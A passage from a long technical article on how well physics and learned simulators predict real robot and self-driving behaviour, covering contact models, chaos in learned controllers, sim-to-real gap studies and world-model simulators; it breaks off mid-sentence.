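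$$F = k\,\delta\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness and $b$ the damping (the force is never allowed to become negative). MuJoCo softens the contact in a different way, which makes the calculation fast and guarantees a unique answer. Bullet treats objects as rigid and improves its answer by repeated correction, but may stop before the answer has settled.

The researchers had recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to fit the recordings, then measured the average error that remained.

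| Simulator | Position error | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction (measured: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |

Smaller time steps didn't improve any of the results, which suggests that most of the remaining error was model error. The friction column also suggests this. Each simulator fitted best with a friction coefficient that differed from the measured one, presumably because the adjusted value compensated for another error in the model. A coefficient tuned this way may not work for another object or surface.

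Acosta and colleagues are nonetheless fairly positive about the simulators, and an error of a centimetre or two is good enough for many purposes. But the errors on some tosses were much worse than the average. Occasionally the real cube bounced and settled on a different face while the simulated cube slid, and all three simulators were inaccurate on some tosses in which an edge or corner struck the table. Those cases determine the verdict of any test that depends on which way up an object lands.

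The team also simulated 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in the simulators Drake and MuJoCo. Over the 50 milliseconds around each impact, both reproduced the main vertical motion well. They did worse when the robot landed on the backs of its feet and twisted. The simulators modeled contact at single points, which cannot resist twisting as the contact area of a real foot can.

Some impacts would remain unpredictable even with better equations. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes robot experiments in which several contacts were meant to happen at the same instant. Slight differences in timing and vibration made what happened just after impact unpredictable in every repetition. A simulator of such impacts would have to match the spread of real outcomes, because there is no single outcome to match.

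Contact code can also contain plain mistakes. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which a robot puts a can into a basket. In one run the robot placed the can correctly, but the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot's controller. The cause was a fixed threshold that made the physics engine, PhysX, mishandle small pieces of thin walls. PhysX typically reported an overlap of about 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket when the two were not touching. Removing such an overlap in one step requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

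On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one controller's 44 failures included an event of this kind. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with the ejection slowed down, only 21 of the 40 passed, so the simulator did not cause all of these failures. Some errors produced false successes, as when a can flew up and landed back in the basket. After the team corrected the threshold, the controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before. On 39 other tasks, the correction made almost no difference. The faulty runs replayed bit for bit, so checking for flakiness would not have revealed the problem.

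### The hawkmoth dispute

For exact predictions, a small error in the equations does about as much damage as a small error in the start. Suppose a simulator gets velocities wrong by up to $\eta$. In a chaotic system with Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the error in position after a time $t$ is then roughly

$$d(t) \approx \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\left(e^{\lambda t} - 1\right),$$

which is almost what a starting error of size $\eta/\lambda$ would produce. If $\lambda$ is 2 per second and the simulator is wrong about a pedestrian's velocity by 5 centimetres per second, this is like misplacing the pedestrian by 2.5 centimetres at the start. The error is under 2 centimetres after a quarter of a second, and the forecast is worthless after three seconds.

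Philosophers of science disagree about whether model error damages probabilistic forecasts more than measurement error does. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* that it does. An ensemble of simulations can still give good probabilities when the starting state is uncertain, provided its equations are right. Wrong equations make the ensemble spread out incorrectly, so its probabilities can be wrong too, and running more simulations won't fix them. This problem became known as the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect (sensitivity to initial conditions).

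The argument relies on *structural stability*, which means that every sufficiently small change to a system's equations leaves the overall pattern of its paths the same. Hyperbolic systems generally have this property, and shadowing applies to them whether the error at each step comes from rounding or from slightly wrong equations. Other systems can behave very differently after a small change. If the 4 in $4x(1-x)$ becomes 3.80, the rule still produces chaos. If it becomes 3.84, nearly every starting value settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.149, 0.488 and 0.959. A machine that failed whenever $x$ passed 0.955 would never fail at 3.80, but would fail on every third step at 3.84.

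Navas, Nabergall and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model error seems to destroy forecasts faster than ordinary chaos in some cases, but question how common this is. Mathematicians have proved that the rule above is structurally unstable, because every multiplier that produces chaos has others arbitrarily close to it that produce repeating cycles. They have also proved that the share of multipliers that produce chaos approaches 100% in smaller and smaller ranges just below 4. So a harmful small change to the multiplier always exists, but near 4 a small change chosen at random is very unlikely to be harmful.

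Frigg and Smith's reply, *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), restates their claim as a conditional: if a model is structurally unstable, then error in its structure limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities useful for decisions. Lam's *Climate modelling and structural stability* (2021) likewise notes that "hawkmoth effect" usually refers to structural error combined with structural instability, though people often use the term loosely.

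To apply the conditional to a particular simulator, Frigg and Smith's side needs the premise that the simulator is structurally unstable. To show that its failure rates are misleading, they would also need evidence that its actual errors distort those rates within the period that matters. The critics need the premise that realistic errors change the probabilities only a little over that period. Neither claim about errors follows from the definition of structural stability, which doesn't involve probabilities or time limits. For a robot simulator, the practical way to decide is to compare its failure rates with the real robot's.

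In this example, approximation errors can affect limits less than rates. For any multiplier $r$ between 0 and 4, the rule $r\,x(1-x)$ never produces a value above $r/4$. Raising $r$ from 3.80 to 3.84 turns chaos into a cycle, but raises this limit only from 0.95 to 0.96. An engineer could have used a bound on the error in $r$ to establish in advance that $x$ would stay below 0.97 in both cases.

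## Does a learned controller remove chaos or create it?

In a closed loop, the controller's actions affect how fast errors grow, so the same machine can be chaotic under one controller and steady under another. A Lyapunov exponent therefore describes the machine, its surroundings and its controller together.

### Balancing a pole

Take a one-metre pole standing upright on a movable cart, with nearly all its weight at the top. If nothing corrects it, a small lean grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second, or by 37% every tenth of a second. Now suppose a controller measures the lean ten times a second and moves the cart so as to subtract $k$ times the measured value. If $x_n$ is the lean at the $n$th measurement, then (simplifying the mechanics a good deal)

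$$x_{n+1} = (1.37 - k)\,x_n.$$

With $k = 1$, each lean is 37% of the one before. Two runs that start from slightly different leans both end upright, so the difference between them shrinks and the exponent is negative. With $k = 3$, the multiplier is −1.63, so the controller overshoots and the pole leans further to the opposite side at every step. Errors grow faster than they would with no feedback. The motion isn't chaotic, though, because the pole falls over instead of staying within bounds.

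Good feedback also stops sensor errors from building up. If $k = 1$ and the measurements are wrong by up to 1 degree, each step adds at most 1 degree of new error and shrinks the old error to 37%. The lean then settles to within $1/(1-0.37) \approx 1.6$ degrees of upright. Nobody can predict its exact value a minute ahead, but this limit holds as long as the equation remains accurate.

### Control by small nudges

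Very small corrections can be enough to control a chaotic system. The method in *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) uses the fact that such a system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths, all of them unstable. The system comes close to one, follows it briefly and then leaves. The method is to choose a path that would give good performance, wait until the system comes near it, and then slightly change an adjustable setting so that the system moves onto the path instead of away from it.

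The rule $4x(1-x)$ shows how this works. It maps 0.75 to itself, but a small distance from 0.75 doubles at each step. Suppose an operator may change the multiplier 4 by up to 0.05. From $x = 0.754$, the unaltered rule gives 0.742, which is twice as far from 0.75. A multiplier of 4.043 gives 0.7499, so the next correction can be much smaller. A change of 0.05 is enough only when $x$ is within about 0.005 of 0.75, so the operator has to wait until it is, which happens on about one step in 145. Halving the permitted change would roughly double the wait.

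Ott and colleagues also worked out how noise affects the controlled system. If the noise never exceeds a bound that depends on the largest permitted nudge, the system stays near the chosen path. If larger disturbances are possible but rare, one eventually throws the system off, and it wanders chaotically until it happens to return. An engineer could therefore claim a limit on how far the system strays only if the noise were known to stay within that bound. Otherwise, the engineer could only claim a rate at which the system escapes.

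The method needs only measurements of how the system behaves near the path, not equations, and experimenters had used it on a physical system by August 1990. Learned controllers can do something similar. *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings* (2026) describes one that steers reconstructed versions of Lorenz's convection model to a target, mostly by keeping them in regions where the motion already tends to converge. Another holds upright a double pendulum that would otherwise fall.

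### Trained walkers

Engineers often train robot controllers by *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulator and training adjusts it to collect more reward, a score the designer defines. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponents these controllers produce. They used three training methods, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. They trained three controllers for each combination of method and task.

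To estimate the exponents, they followed runs of 1,000 steps from 20 starting states, tracking small displacements of $10^{-4}$ in every dimension of the state. Every 10 steps they recorded how much the displacements had grown, then shrank them and set them back at right angles to one another. Without this resetting, all the displacements would line up with the fastest-growing direction and soon stop being small. They averaged the logarithm of the growth to get the exponents.

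With no controller, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so errors neither grew nor shrank. SAC and TD3 made the largest exponent negative on the point-mass and pole tasks, while Dreamer made it slightly positive. On standing, walking and both running tasks, all three methods produced chaos. The largest exponent was positive but the sum of all the exponents was negative, so errors grew in some directions while the motion stayed within a limited region.

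In one test, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards differed considerably, even though the controller and simulator were both deterministic.

A walker that receives no commands doesn't walk, so the comparison with no controller can't show whether the chaos comes from the training or is an unavoidable part of walking. Showing that it comes from the training requires a second controller that walks equally well without chaos.

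### Training against divergence

Young and Pugeault tried to produce steadier controllers by changing how Dreamer trains. Dreamer includes a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and the predictions vary a little at random. The modified method predicts three futures from the same state and adds a penalty for the differences between them:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{t}\left[\operatorname{Var}(S_t) + \operatorname{Var}(H_t)\right].$$

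Here $S_t$ stands for the three predicted states at step $t$, and $H_t$ for the network's three internal states. The table shows the largest exponent and the total reward, out of a possible 1,000.

| Task | Exponent, Dreamer | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, Dreamer | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 |
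| Pole, swing up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 |

The penalty made only the point mass stable. In the walking task, it reduced the exponent by 13%, which lengthens the predictability horizon by about 15%. With the penalty, an error doubles about every 4.9 steps instead of about every 4.3.

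The controllers with the penalty also handled noisy sensors better on four of the six tasks tested. They did better at swinging up the pole, where the exponent had risen, but not at standing, where it had fallen by more than half. The exponent is evidently not a reliable guide to how well a controller handles noise.

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) introduced a later method that worked much better. It took controllers that already performed well, recorded each one's best run, and trained it further with a reward for staying close to that run. For a simulated humanoid walking under SAC, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, which raised the time for an error to double from under 4 steps to about 200. The reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940, so most of the original chaos was unnecessary for walking.

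Young and Pugeault blame the original reward, which depended only on the humanoid's torso height, torso angle and speed, and so did nothing to keep small differences in the limbs from growing. The extra training rewards consistency in everything the controller senses, although it may work poorly when the humanoid starts far from the recorded run.

Results with another training method, PPO, were mixed, and the exponent for the two-legged walker's walking task rose. On the humanoid's walking task, PPO without the extra training had an exponent of only 0.0117, far below SAC's, but its reward was 28 out of 1,000, which shows that a robot can behave consistently and still fail at its task.

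### Testing after a small update

Chaos also affects how total reward responds to small changes in the controller. In reinforcement learning, total reward usually includes a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves that if $\lambda$ exceeds $-\ln\gamma$, total reward as a function of the controller's parameters can be *fractal*, meaning jagged at every scale, with no well-defined slope.

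Suppose an update changes the parameters by a small amount $\delta$. The resulting difference in the state after $t$ steps is roughly proportional to $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, and discounting multiplies its effect on the reward by $\gamma^t$. Step $t$ therefore changes the total by an amount proportional to

$$\delta\, e^{\lambda t}\gamma^t = \delta\, e^{(\lambda + \ln\gamma)t}.$$

If $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, these contributions shrink over time, and the total change is at most proportional to $\delta$. If $\lambda$ is above it, they grow until the predictability horizon, at about $T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ steps. The total change can then be as large as a multiple of

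$$\gamma^{T} = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda} < 1.$$

For the common value $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.01 per step, and all seven of the original Dreamer exponents exceed it. For walking, the exponent is 0.1614 and $\alpha$ is about 0.06, so making an update a million times smaller would reduce the bound on the change in reward by a factor of only 2.4.

This is a worst case, because if every state earned the same reward, the total would be smooth however chaotic the motion. Wang and colleagues also note that the total is smooth for any run of finite length if the physics is smooth, but the slope can be enormous. With an exponent of 0.16, an error can grow nearly nine-million-fold in 100 steps, so the smoothness may appear only for changes too small to matter. In their experiments with randomly chosen controllers, reward varied smoothly for a simple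 pendulum. For a two-link pendulum and a one-legged hopper, it became extremely jagged as $\gamma$ approached 0.99.

A tester therefore can't assume that a new version will pass just because a version with almost the same parameters did. Even if the failure rate stays at 3%, the new version may fail in a different 3% of runs. If engineers update a robot after a simulated collision and rerun that one scenario, a pass may mean only that the robot and the pedestrian took slightly different paths. The engineers need to compare the two versions' failure rates over many nearby starts.

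Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured how much a single training update can change a controller's reward. Starting from the same controller, they applied alternative updates, each computed from a different random batch of training data. With ordinary PPO, the standard deviation of the resulting rewards was 799 points for a two-legged walker and 106 for a four-legged robot. A modified training method reduced the walker's standard deviation to 196 but raised that of a cheetah-like robot from 265 to 413. They did not measure exponents, so chaos may not be the only cause of the variation.

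The training method also matters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) randomly changed the parameters of controllers trained with PPO and controllers trained with evolution strategies, which test many random variations of a controller. The controllers trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large before losing their task, depending on how losing the task was defined.

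### Noise and outcomes

The benchmarks above contain no randomness, but real motors and sensors do. Noise makes a single run even less predictable, but it can make averages less sensitive to the starting state. With noise, each starting state leads to a spread of possible futures, and the spreads from two almost identical starts may overlap almost completely.

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) proved a version of this in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*. If the probabilities of the next state change gradually enough with the present state, the distribution of total rewards also changes gradually with the starting state. This condition fails for a chaotic system without noise, which they regard as a special case. That view is plausible for robots, but the proof assumes the condition without showing that any particular robot meets it. The proof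 covers changes to the starting state, not updates to the controller.

A run can also end safely even when its detailed motion is chaotic. When Dreamer balanced a pole, small differences grew into different patterns of swaying, but the pole stayed in a high-reward region and the rewards were stable. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found negative exponents for three simple machines under learned controllers and positive ones for four machines with several links, yet their best method solved all seven tasks. But chaos can cause failures. Young and Pugeault show a humanoid that falls over under SAC but stays upright from the same start after the extra training, and they attribute the fall to the unstable motion.

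Learned controllers have produced stable walking since at least 2017. *Combining Trajectory Optimization, Supervised Machine Learning, and Model Structure* (2017) describes a controller for a two-legged robot that makes small errors shrink from one stride to the next at each of the fixed speeds checked. While stepping in place, the robot could recover from a push of up to 150 newtons. These results are evidence of stability near the intended gait, but a large enough push or an unfamiliar surface could still take the robot outside that region.

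A single exponent averages over a whole run, so it can obscure where the dangerous states are. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) mapped error growth from every starting position on a grid. Strong growth near an obstacle can be a good sign, because neighbouring paths may separate to pass it on different sides. But the map shows only the separation, so a tester still has to check that both paths are safe. Nasir and Zenati also looked for places other than the goal where many runs ended, and restarted the controller there to see whether it could escape. These checks revealed faults in controllers that had seemed successful based on their rewards.

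If $\sigma$ is the largest growth rate anywhere in a region, two runs that start there a distance $\delta$ apart are at most $\delta e^{\sigma T}$ apart after $T$ steps. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $T = 20$, starts within 1.3 centimetres of each other end within 10 centimetres. This guarantee holds only if $\sigma$ also covers the states between the grid points. A grid is also hard to use for complicated robots. The simulated walker's state has 18 numbers, so even ten values for each would require a billion billion starting states.

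*Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) presents similar maps for vehicles moving through changing currents. The boundaries between different kinds of path shifted with the controller's settings, such as how far ahead it planned. A map made before the controller is updated may therefore be wrong afterwards.

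Measurements on physical machines seem to be scarce, and the closest recent examples don't show whether learned controllers are chaotic outside simulators. *UF-RNN* (2025) reports exponents for a door-opening robot, but they describe the neural network's internal state, not the robot's motion. *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (McClain and Bhadani, 2025) simulates ten cars on a circular road. Tiny differences in speed grew into stop-and-go waves, and replacing one driver with a hand-designed controller prevented the waves, even when the other drivers reacted half a second late.

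*Control of Powered Ankle-Foot Prostheses on Compliant Terrain* (Karakasis, Scully and colleagues, 2025) did measure exponents on hardware, again with hand-designed controllers. Three people without amputations walked on a soft treadmill with a powered ankle attached to one leg, for about 200 strides per trial. Nobody can restart a person from almost exactly the same posture, so the researchers estimated the exponents by finding similar moments in the recorded motion and measuring how quickly the motions that followed diverged. The exponents were positive, but none of the walkers used the handrails.

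## How closely do simulated tests match real ones?

Errors in the starting state, the arithmetic and the equations can cancel or compound, so it is hard to calculate in advance how wrong a simulated test will be. The alternative is to run the same test in a simulator and in the real world and compare the results. Engineers call the difference the *sim-to-real gap*, or reality gap.

### One small car, four kinds of test

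Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this comparison with a small model car and a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the car and its indoor track. They tested the car in four ways:

- In simulation, both the car and its sensors were virtual.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove around the real room, but the driving software received simulated camera images and distance readings.
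- In mixed-reality tests, the real car used its real sensors, and a program inserted virtual objects into the readings.
- In real tests, nothing was virtual.

The team tried two driving systems. One was a single neural network, trained on real images from the same room, that turned camera images into steering commands. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with a lidar-type sensor, which measures distances with light, and then planned a path around them.

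Neither system failed on an easy course with obstacles on the straights. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in an unfamiliar room. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving the track.

| System and course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
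| Single network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator made the single network look worse than it was and the modular system look better than it was. In the new room, it made the single network look better than it was. Because the simulator erred in both directions, a tester couldn't have corrected the results with a fixed safety margin.

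The team also measured parts of the gap separately. To measure the *actuation gap*, they sent the same recorded commands to the real and simulated cars. The simulated car travelled 30% too far in a straight line and stopped in 12% less distance. Its left turns were 45% too tight but its right turns only 14%, perhaps because it had been calibrated on right turns.

The *perception gap*, the difference between simulated and real sensor data, was smaller in mixed reality than in pure simulation. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. Simulated distance readings were wrong by about 11 centimetres on average, compared with 4 in mixed reality.

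The *behaviour gap* is the difference in how the car drove, which the team measured with the *Fréchet distance*. If a person walked along one path and a dog along the other, neither ever turning back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest lead that would let both finish. For the single network on the hard course, the distance from the real runs was 3.25 metres in simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality, on a track only about 4 metres across. For the modular system, it was 1.37 metres in simulation and 0.84 metres in mixed reality.

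Errors in perception mattered more than errors in actuation. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests used the real car's motion, yet the single network still failed every run on the hard course. When the team gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car stopped failing, and the Fréchet distance between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This is probably because feedback corrects errors in motion. If the car turns too tightly, the next camera image shows this and the controller can steer back, but it has no similar way to correct an image that is itself wrong.

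Four failures in only eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the identical counts in real and mixed-reality tests don't show that the rates were equal. The modular system's collisions happened at the same place in both, which is better evidence that the tests match. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests it hit a different obstacle, so even the failures those tests did produce only partly matched the real ones.

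The track was simple and the simulator's images were not very realistic, which may have widened the gap. The researchers expect similar problems, to differing degrees, with industrial simulators and full-size cars. A chart in the lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) shows a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment with small cars. When the testers corrupted the camera images in the same way in simulation and in the real world, 58% of the failures occurred in both.

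### Fitting a simulation to a real flight

A tester can also adjust a simulation until it reproduces a real event. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Lugano, describes a program that does this for drones. Starting from the log of one real flight past a cargo container, the program placed an obstacle in the simulator, flew the simulated drone, and compared its path with the real one. It then moved, turned or resized the obstacle and kept any change that brought the paths closer together.

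From one starting arrangement, the search reduced the Fréchet distance between the real and simulated flights from 6.87 to 1.14 metres. By another measure of path difference, the best simulated flight differed from the real one by 63. Repeated runs of the same simulated test differed from one another by 58.5, so the match was almost as close as the simulator's randomness allowed.

The simulated flight fits the real one well, but the program was given the real path and changed the simulated world to match it, so the fit isn't a successful prediction. In one run it turned the obstacle by 30 degrees and made it 2.8 metres taller. Ten repetitions of the search produced obstacles of different sizes and positions, but much the same flight. A matching path therefore doesn't show that the simulated world is right. One wrong setting may make up for another, as with the friction values that Acosta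 and colleagues tuned for their tossed cube. The fitted simulator should be judged by how well it predicts a flight that the search never used.

The program also searches for failures. It started with a safe simulated flight around one large obstacle, then added a second obstacle and moved it around until the drone flew unsafely. In the resulting test, the drone hesitated, crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%.

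These crashes were simulated, and confirming them would take more than one real flight. If the real drone also crashed 25% of the time, testers would need 11 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

### A realism score of 99.7%

Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, has published a single number for how closely its simulator matches the road. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes the method. Raquel Urtasun is Waabi's founder and chief executive. Waabi records a real drive, then builds a digital twin of the scene, including the weather, the light and the other vehicles. The same release of the driving software drives through the twin in closed loop, typically for tens of seconds. That gives two paths for the same situation, and the score is

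$$\text{realism} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100.$$

Waabi reports 99.7%, which means an average relative distance of 0.3%.

Testing in pairs improves on the more common method of comparing overall statistics, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard in simulation and on the road. Urtasun points out that these statistics can match even when the causes of braking differ. For example, the simulated vehicle might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on a motorway.

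The score is still hard to interpret, because Urtasun doesn't define "relative distance". If it means the gap between the two paths divided by the distance travelled, then for a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, at 30 metres per second, 0.3% is 1.8 metres. A simulated truck that is 1.8 metres ahead of the real one is 0.06 seconds early, which hardly matters, but one that is 1.8 metres to the side is partly in the next lane.

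An average can also hide a few very bad matches. On the same definition, imagine 1,000 paired tests in which 994 match perfectly. In the other six, the real truck brakes to a halt or leaves the road while the simulated one drives on, and the relative distance is 50%. The average relative distance is then

$$\frac{994 \times 0 + 6 \times 0.5}{1{,}000} = 0.003,$$

and the score is 99.7%. The simulator could have missed every serious failure in the set.

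Nothing suggests that this happened at Waabi, but the published examples don't rule it out. Urtasun shows five, all ordinary lane changes and merges, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. They average 99.4%, so their mismatch is about twice the overall figure. Presumably the full set contains a lot of driving even simpler than changing lanes.

Paired tests of ordinary driving would rarely include serious failures. According to Urtasun, human drivers have a life-threatening accident about once in every 10 million miles. At 600 metres per test, about 27 million tests would cover that distance. Simulated and real paths are also likely to diverge most in failures, because a vehicle that clips an obstacle moves very differently over the next few seconds from one that just misses it.

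The distance between paths is also an odd measure of safety, because it tests whether the simulation predicted the exact path. In a chaotic system, two safe drives can end up far apart because the truck let one car merge in front of it instead of two, and this would make the score much worse. A 10-centimetre difference that turned a near miss into a collision would barely change the score if the run ended there. To support a claim about failure rates, Waabi would need to report how often the simulated and real drives had the same outcome, and list the worst mismatches separately.

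Averages have also misled testers of a full-size car. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) corrupted the sensor readings of a Volkswagen Passat in 72 ways. They did this first in recorded data and then, for the corruptions their computers could apply fast enough, while the car drove itself on a public street at 20 kilometres per hour. They compared recordings, not a simulator, with real driving, but the same question about averages arises.

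With one kind of noise, the software still detected 96% of the objects it had found in the clean recording, yet the car failed at all three severities. When the researchers removed some of the lidar points instead, the software detected only 74% of the objects, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity. They found that the software sometimes stopped detecting a vehicle for a few frames and then detected it again. Such gaps barely change the average detection rate, but one at the wrong moment may cause a collision.

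### Simulators that learn from video

The programmers of a hand-built simulator write down shapes, materials and equations of motion. A *learned simulator* is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what the sensors would show next. Developers often call it a *world model*. With $y_t$ for the sensor readings and $u_t$ for the controller's action, it produces

$$y_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,y_{t+1} \mid y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots, u_t\,).$$

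The network draws the next readings at random from a range of possibilities that depends on recent readings and the action. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, until its output resembles the recordings. The programmers don't have to specify the friction of wet leaves or even represent leaves explicitly.

Many learned simulators use *diffusion*. The network starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of several steps, until a picture remains that fits the earlier frames. In a closed-loop test, the simulator has to repeat this process every few frames, because the controller might brake at any moment.

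In NVIDIA's description of its learned driving simulator, OmniDreams (2026), the controller receives the latest camera images and chooses an action. A conventional program then works out the car's new position. OmniDreams generates the next few frames from the updated scene, a text description and its memory of recent frames, and sends them to the controller. Only the images come from the learned model, while conventional software handles the traffic and physics. Because generated frames feed into later ones, a mistake in one can persist or grow, much as numerical error does.

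Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced a learned simulator in February 2026. According to Waymo's *The Waymo World Model* (2026), the simulator builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have registered.

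A learned simulator lets engineers create a new scene by writing a sentence, instead of spending weeks modelling it in a hand-built simulator. The scene can include things that are hard to describe with equations, such as a mattress sliding about on a car roof. Learned simulators also handle departures from a recorded route better than *reconstructions*, which rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions so that testers can drive through it again. A reconstruction breaks down when the simulated car strays far from the route, because no camera filmed the street from there, whereas a learned simulator fills in the missing parts with something plausible. Some of the testing experts Song and colleagues interviewed also saw learned simulators as a way to represent richer interactions between surroundings, sensors and driving software.

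A plausible simulation can still be wrong. Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant in the road. Waymo wants to simulate these scenes because it has little or no real driving in such conditions, but this also leaves it with little or nothing to compare the simulations with. It published the videos without any paired measurements. Testing how the driving software responds to a generated elephant is useful, but it would be risky to rely on how the elephant responds to the car.

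Engineers cannot judge a simulator by how its images look. Stocco's slides compare standard image-quality scores with the behaviour of driving software. Scores that compare one generated image with one real image correlated weakly or negligibly with that behaviour, and several correlated in the wrong direction on some data. Scores that compare whole collections of images did better, though not consistently across tasks.

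### Predicting how robot arms will perform

The best evidence on learned simulators comes from robot arms, because researchers can repeat the same tabletop task hundreds of times. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind controller for a two-armed robot. They adapted Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, to predict what the robot's four cameras would show as the arms moved. The tasks included putting grapes in a box and a snack bar in a lunch bag. They ran each version on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in the generated video and on a real robot. Including later tests, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

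The simulator accurately ranked the eight controllers. It also correctly ranked how much three kinds of change would reduce the best controller's success rate: extra toys on the table reduced it the least, a coloured cloth behind the scene reduced it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up reduced it the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, though it was calculated from only a few data points.

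The team also used a measure of ranking errors, the *mean maximum rank violation*. If $R_i$ is the real success rate under condition $i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j| \quad \text{over those } j \text{ that the simulator ranks wrongly against } i.$$

A ranking mistake counts more when the real success rates are further apart. The score was 0.06, so the worst mistakes involved conditions whose real success rates differed by only about 6 percentage points on average.

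However, the predicted success rates were all lower than the real ones, which ranking and correlation don't measure. If three controllers succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in reality, and a simulator predicts 45%, 35% and 25%, the ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1. An engineer could safely use that simulator to choose the best controller, but not to estimate how often that controller will fail.

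Companies use simulation in large part to choose between software versions. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, ran two navigation programs through tests generated by the method in MazraehKhatiri's thesis. One completed 40.3% of the simulated missions and the other 71.2%. The company later required such tests before each release.

Choromanski and colleagues also looked for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into pictures of the scene and letting the controller act in the generated video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team set up these scenes with real props. Few other studies provide such matched failures, but the team reports them as examples and doesn't say how many predicted hazards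 it tried to reproduce.

The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the results from video. Some videos showed impossible events. In one, a new object appeared on the table while the gripper was handling another.

Other learned simulators tend to err in the more dangerous direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show a robot completing its task after a grasp that should have failed. The straight line that best fits one model's results is

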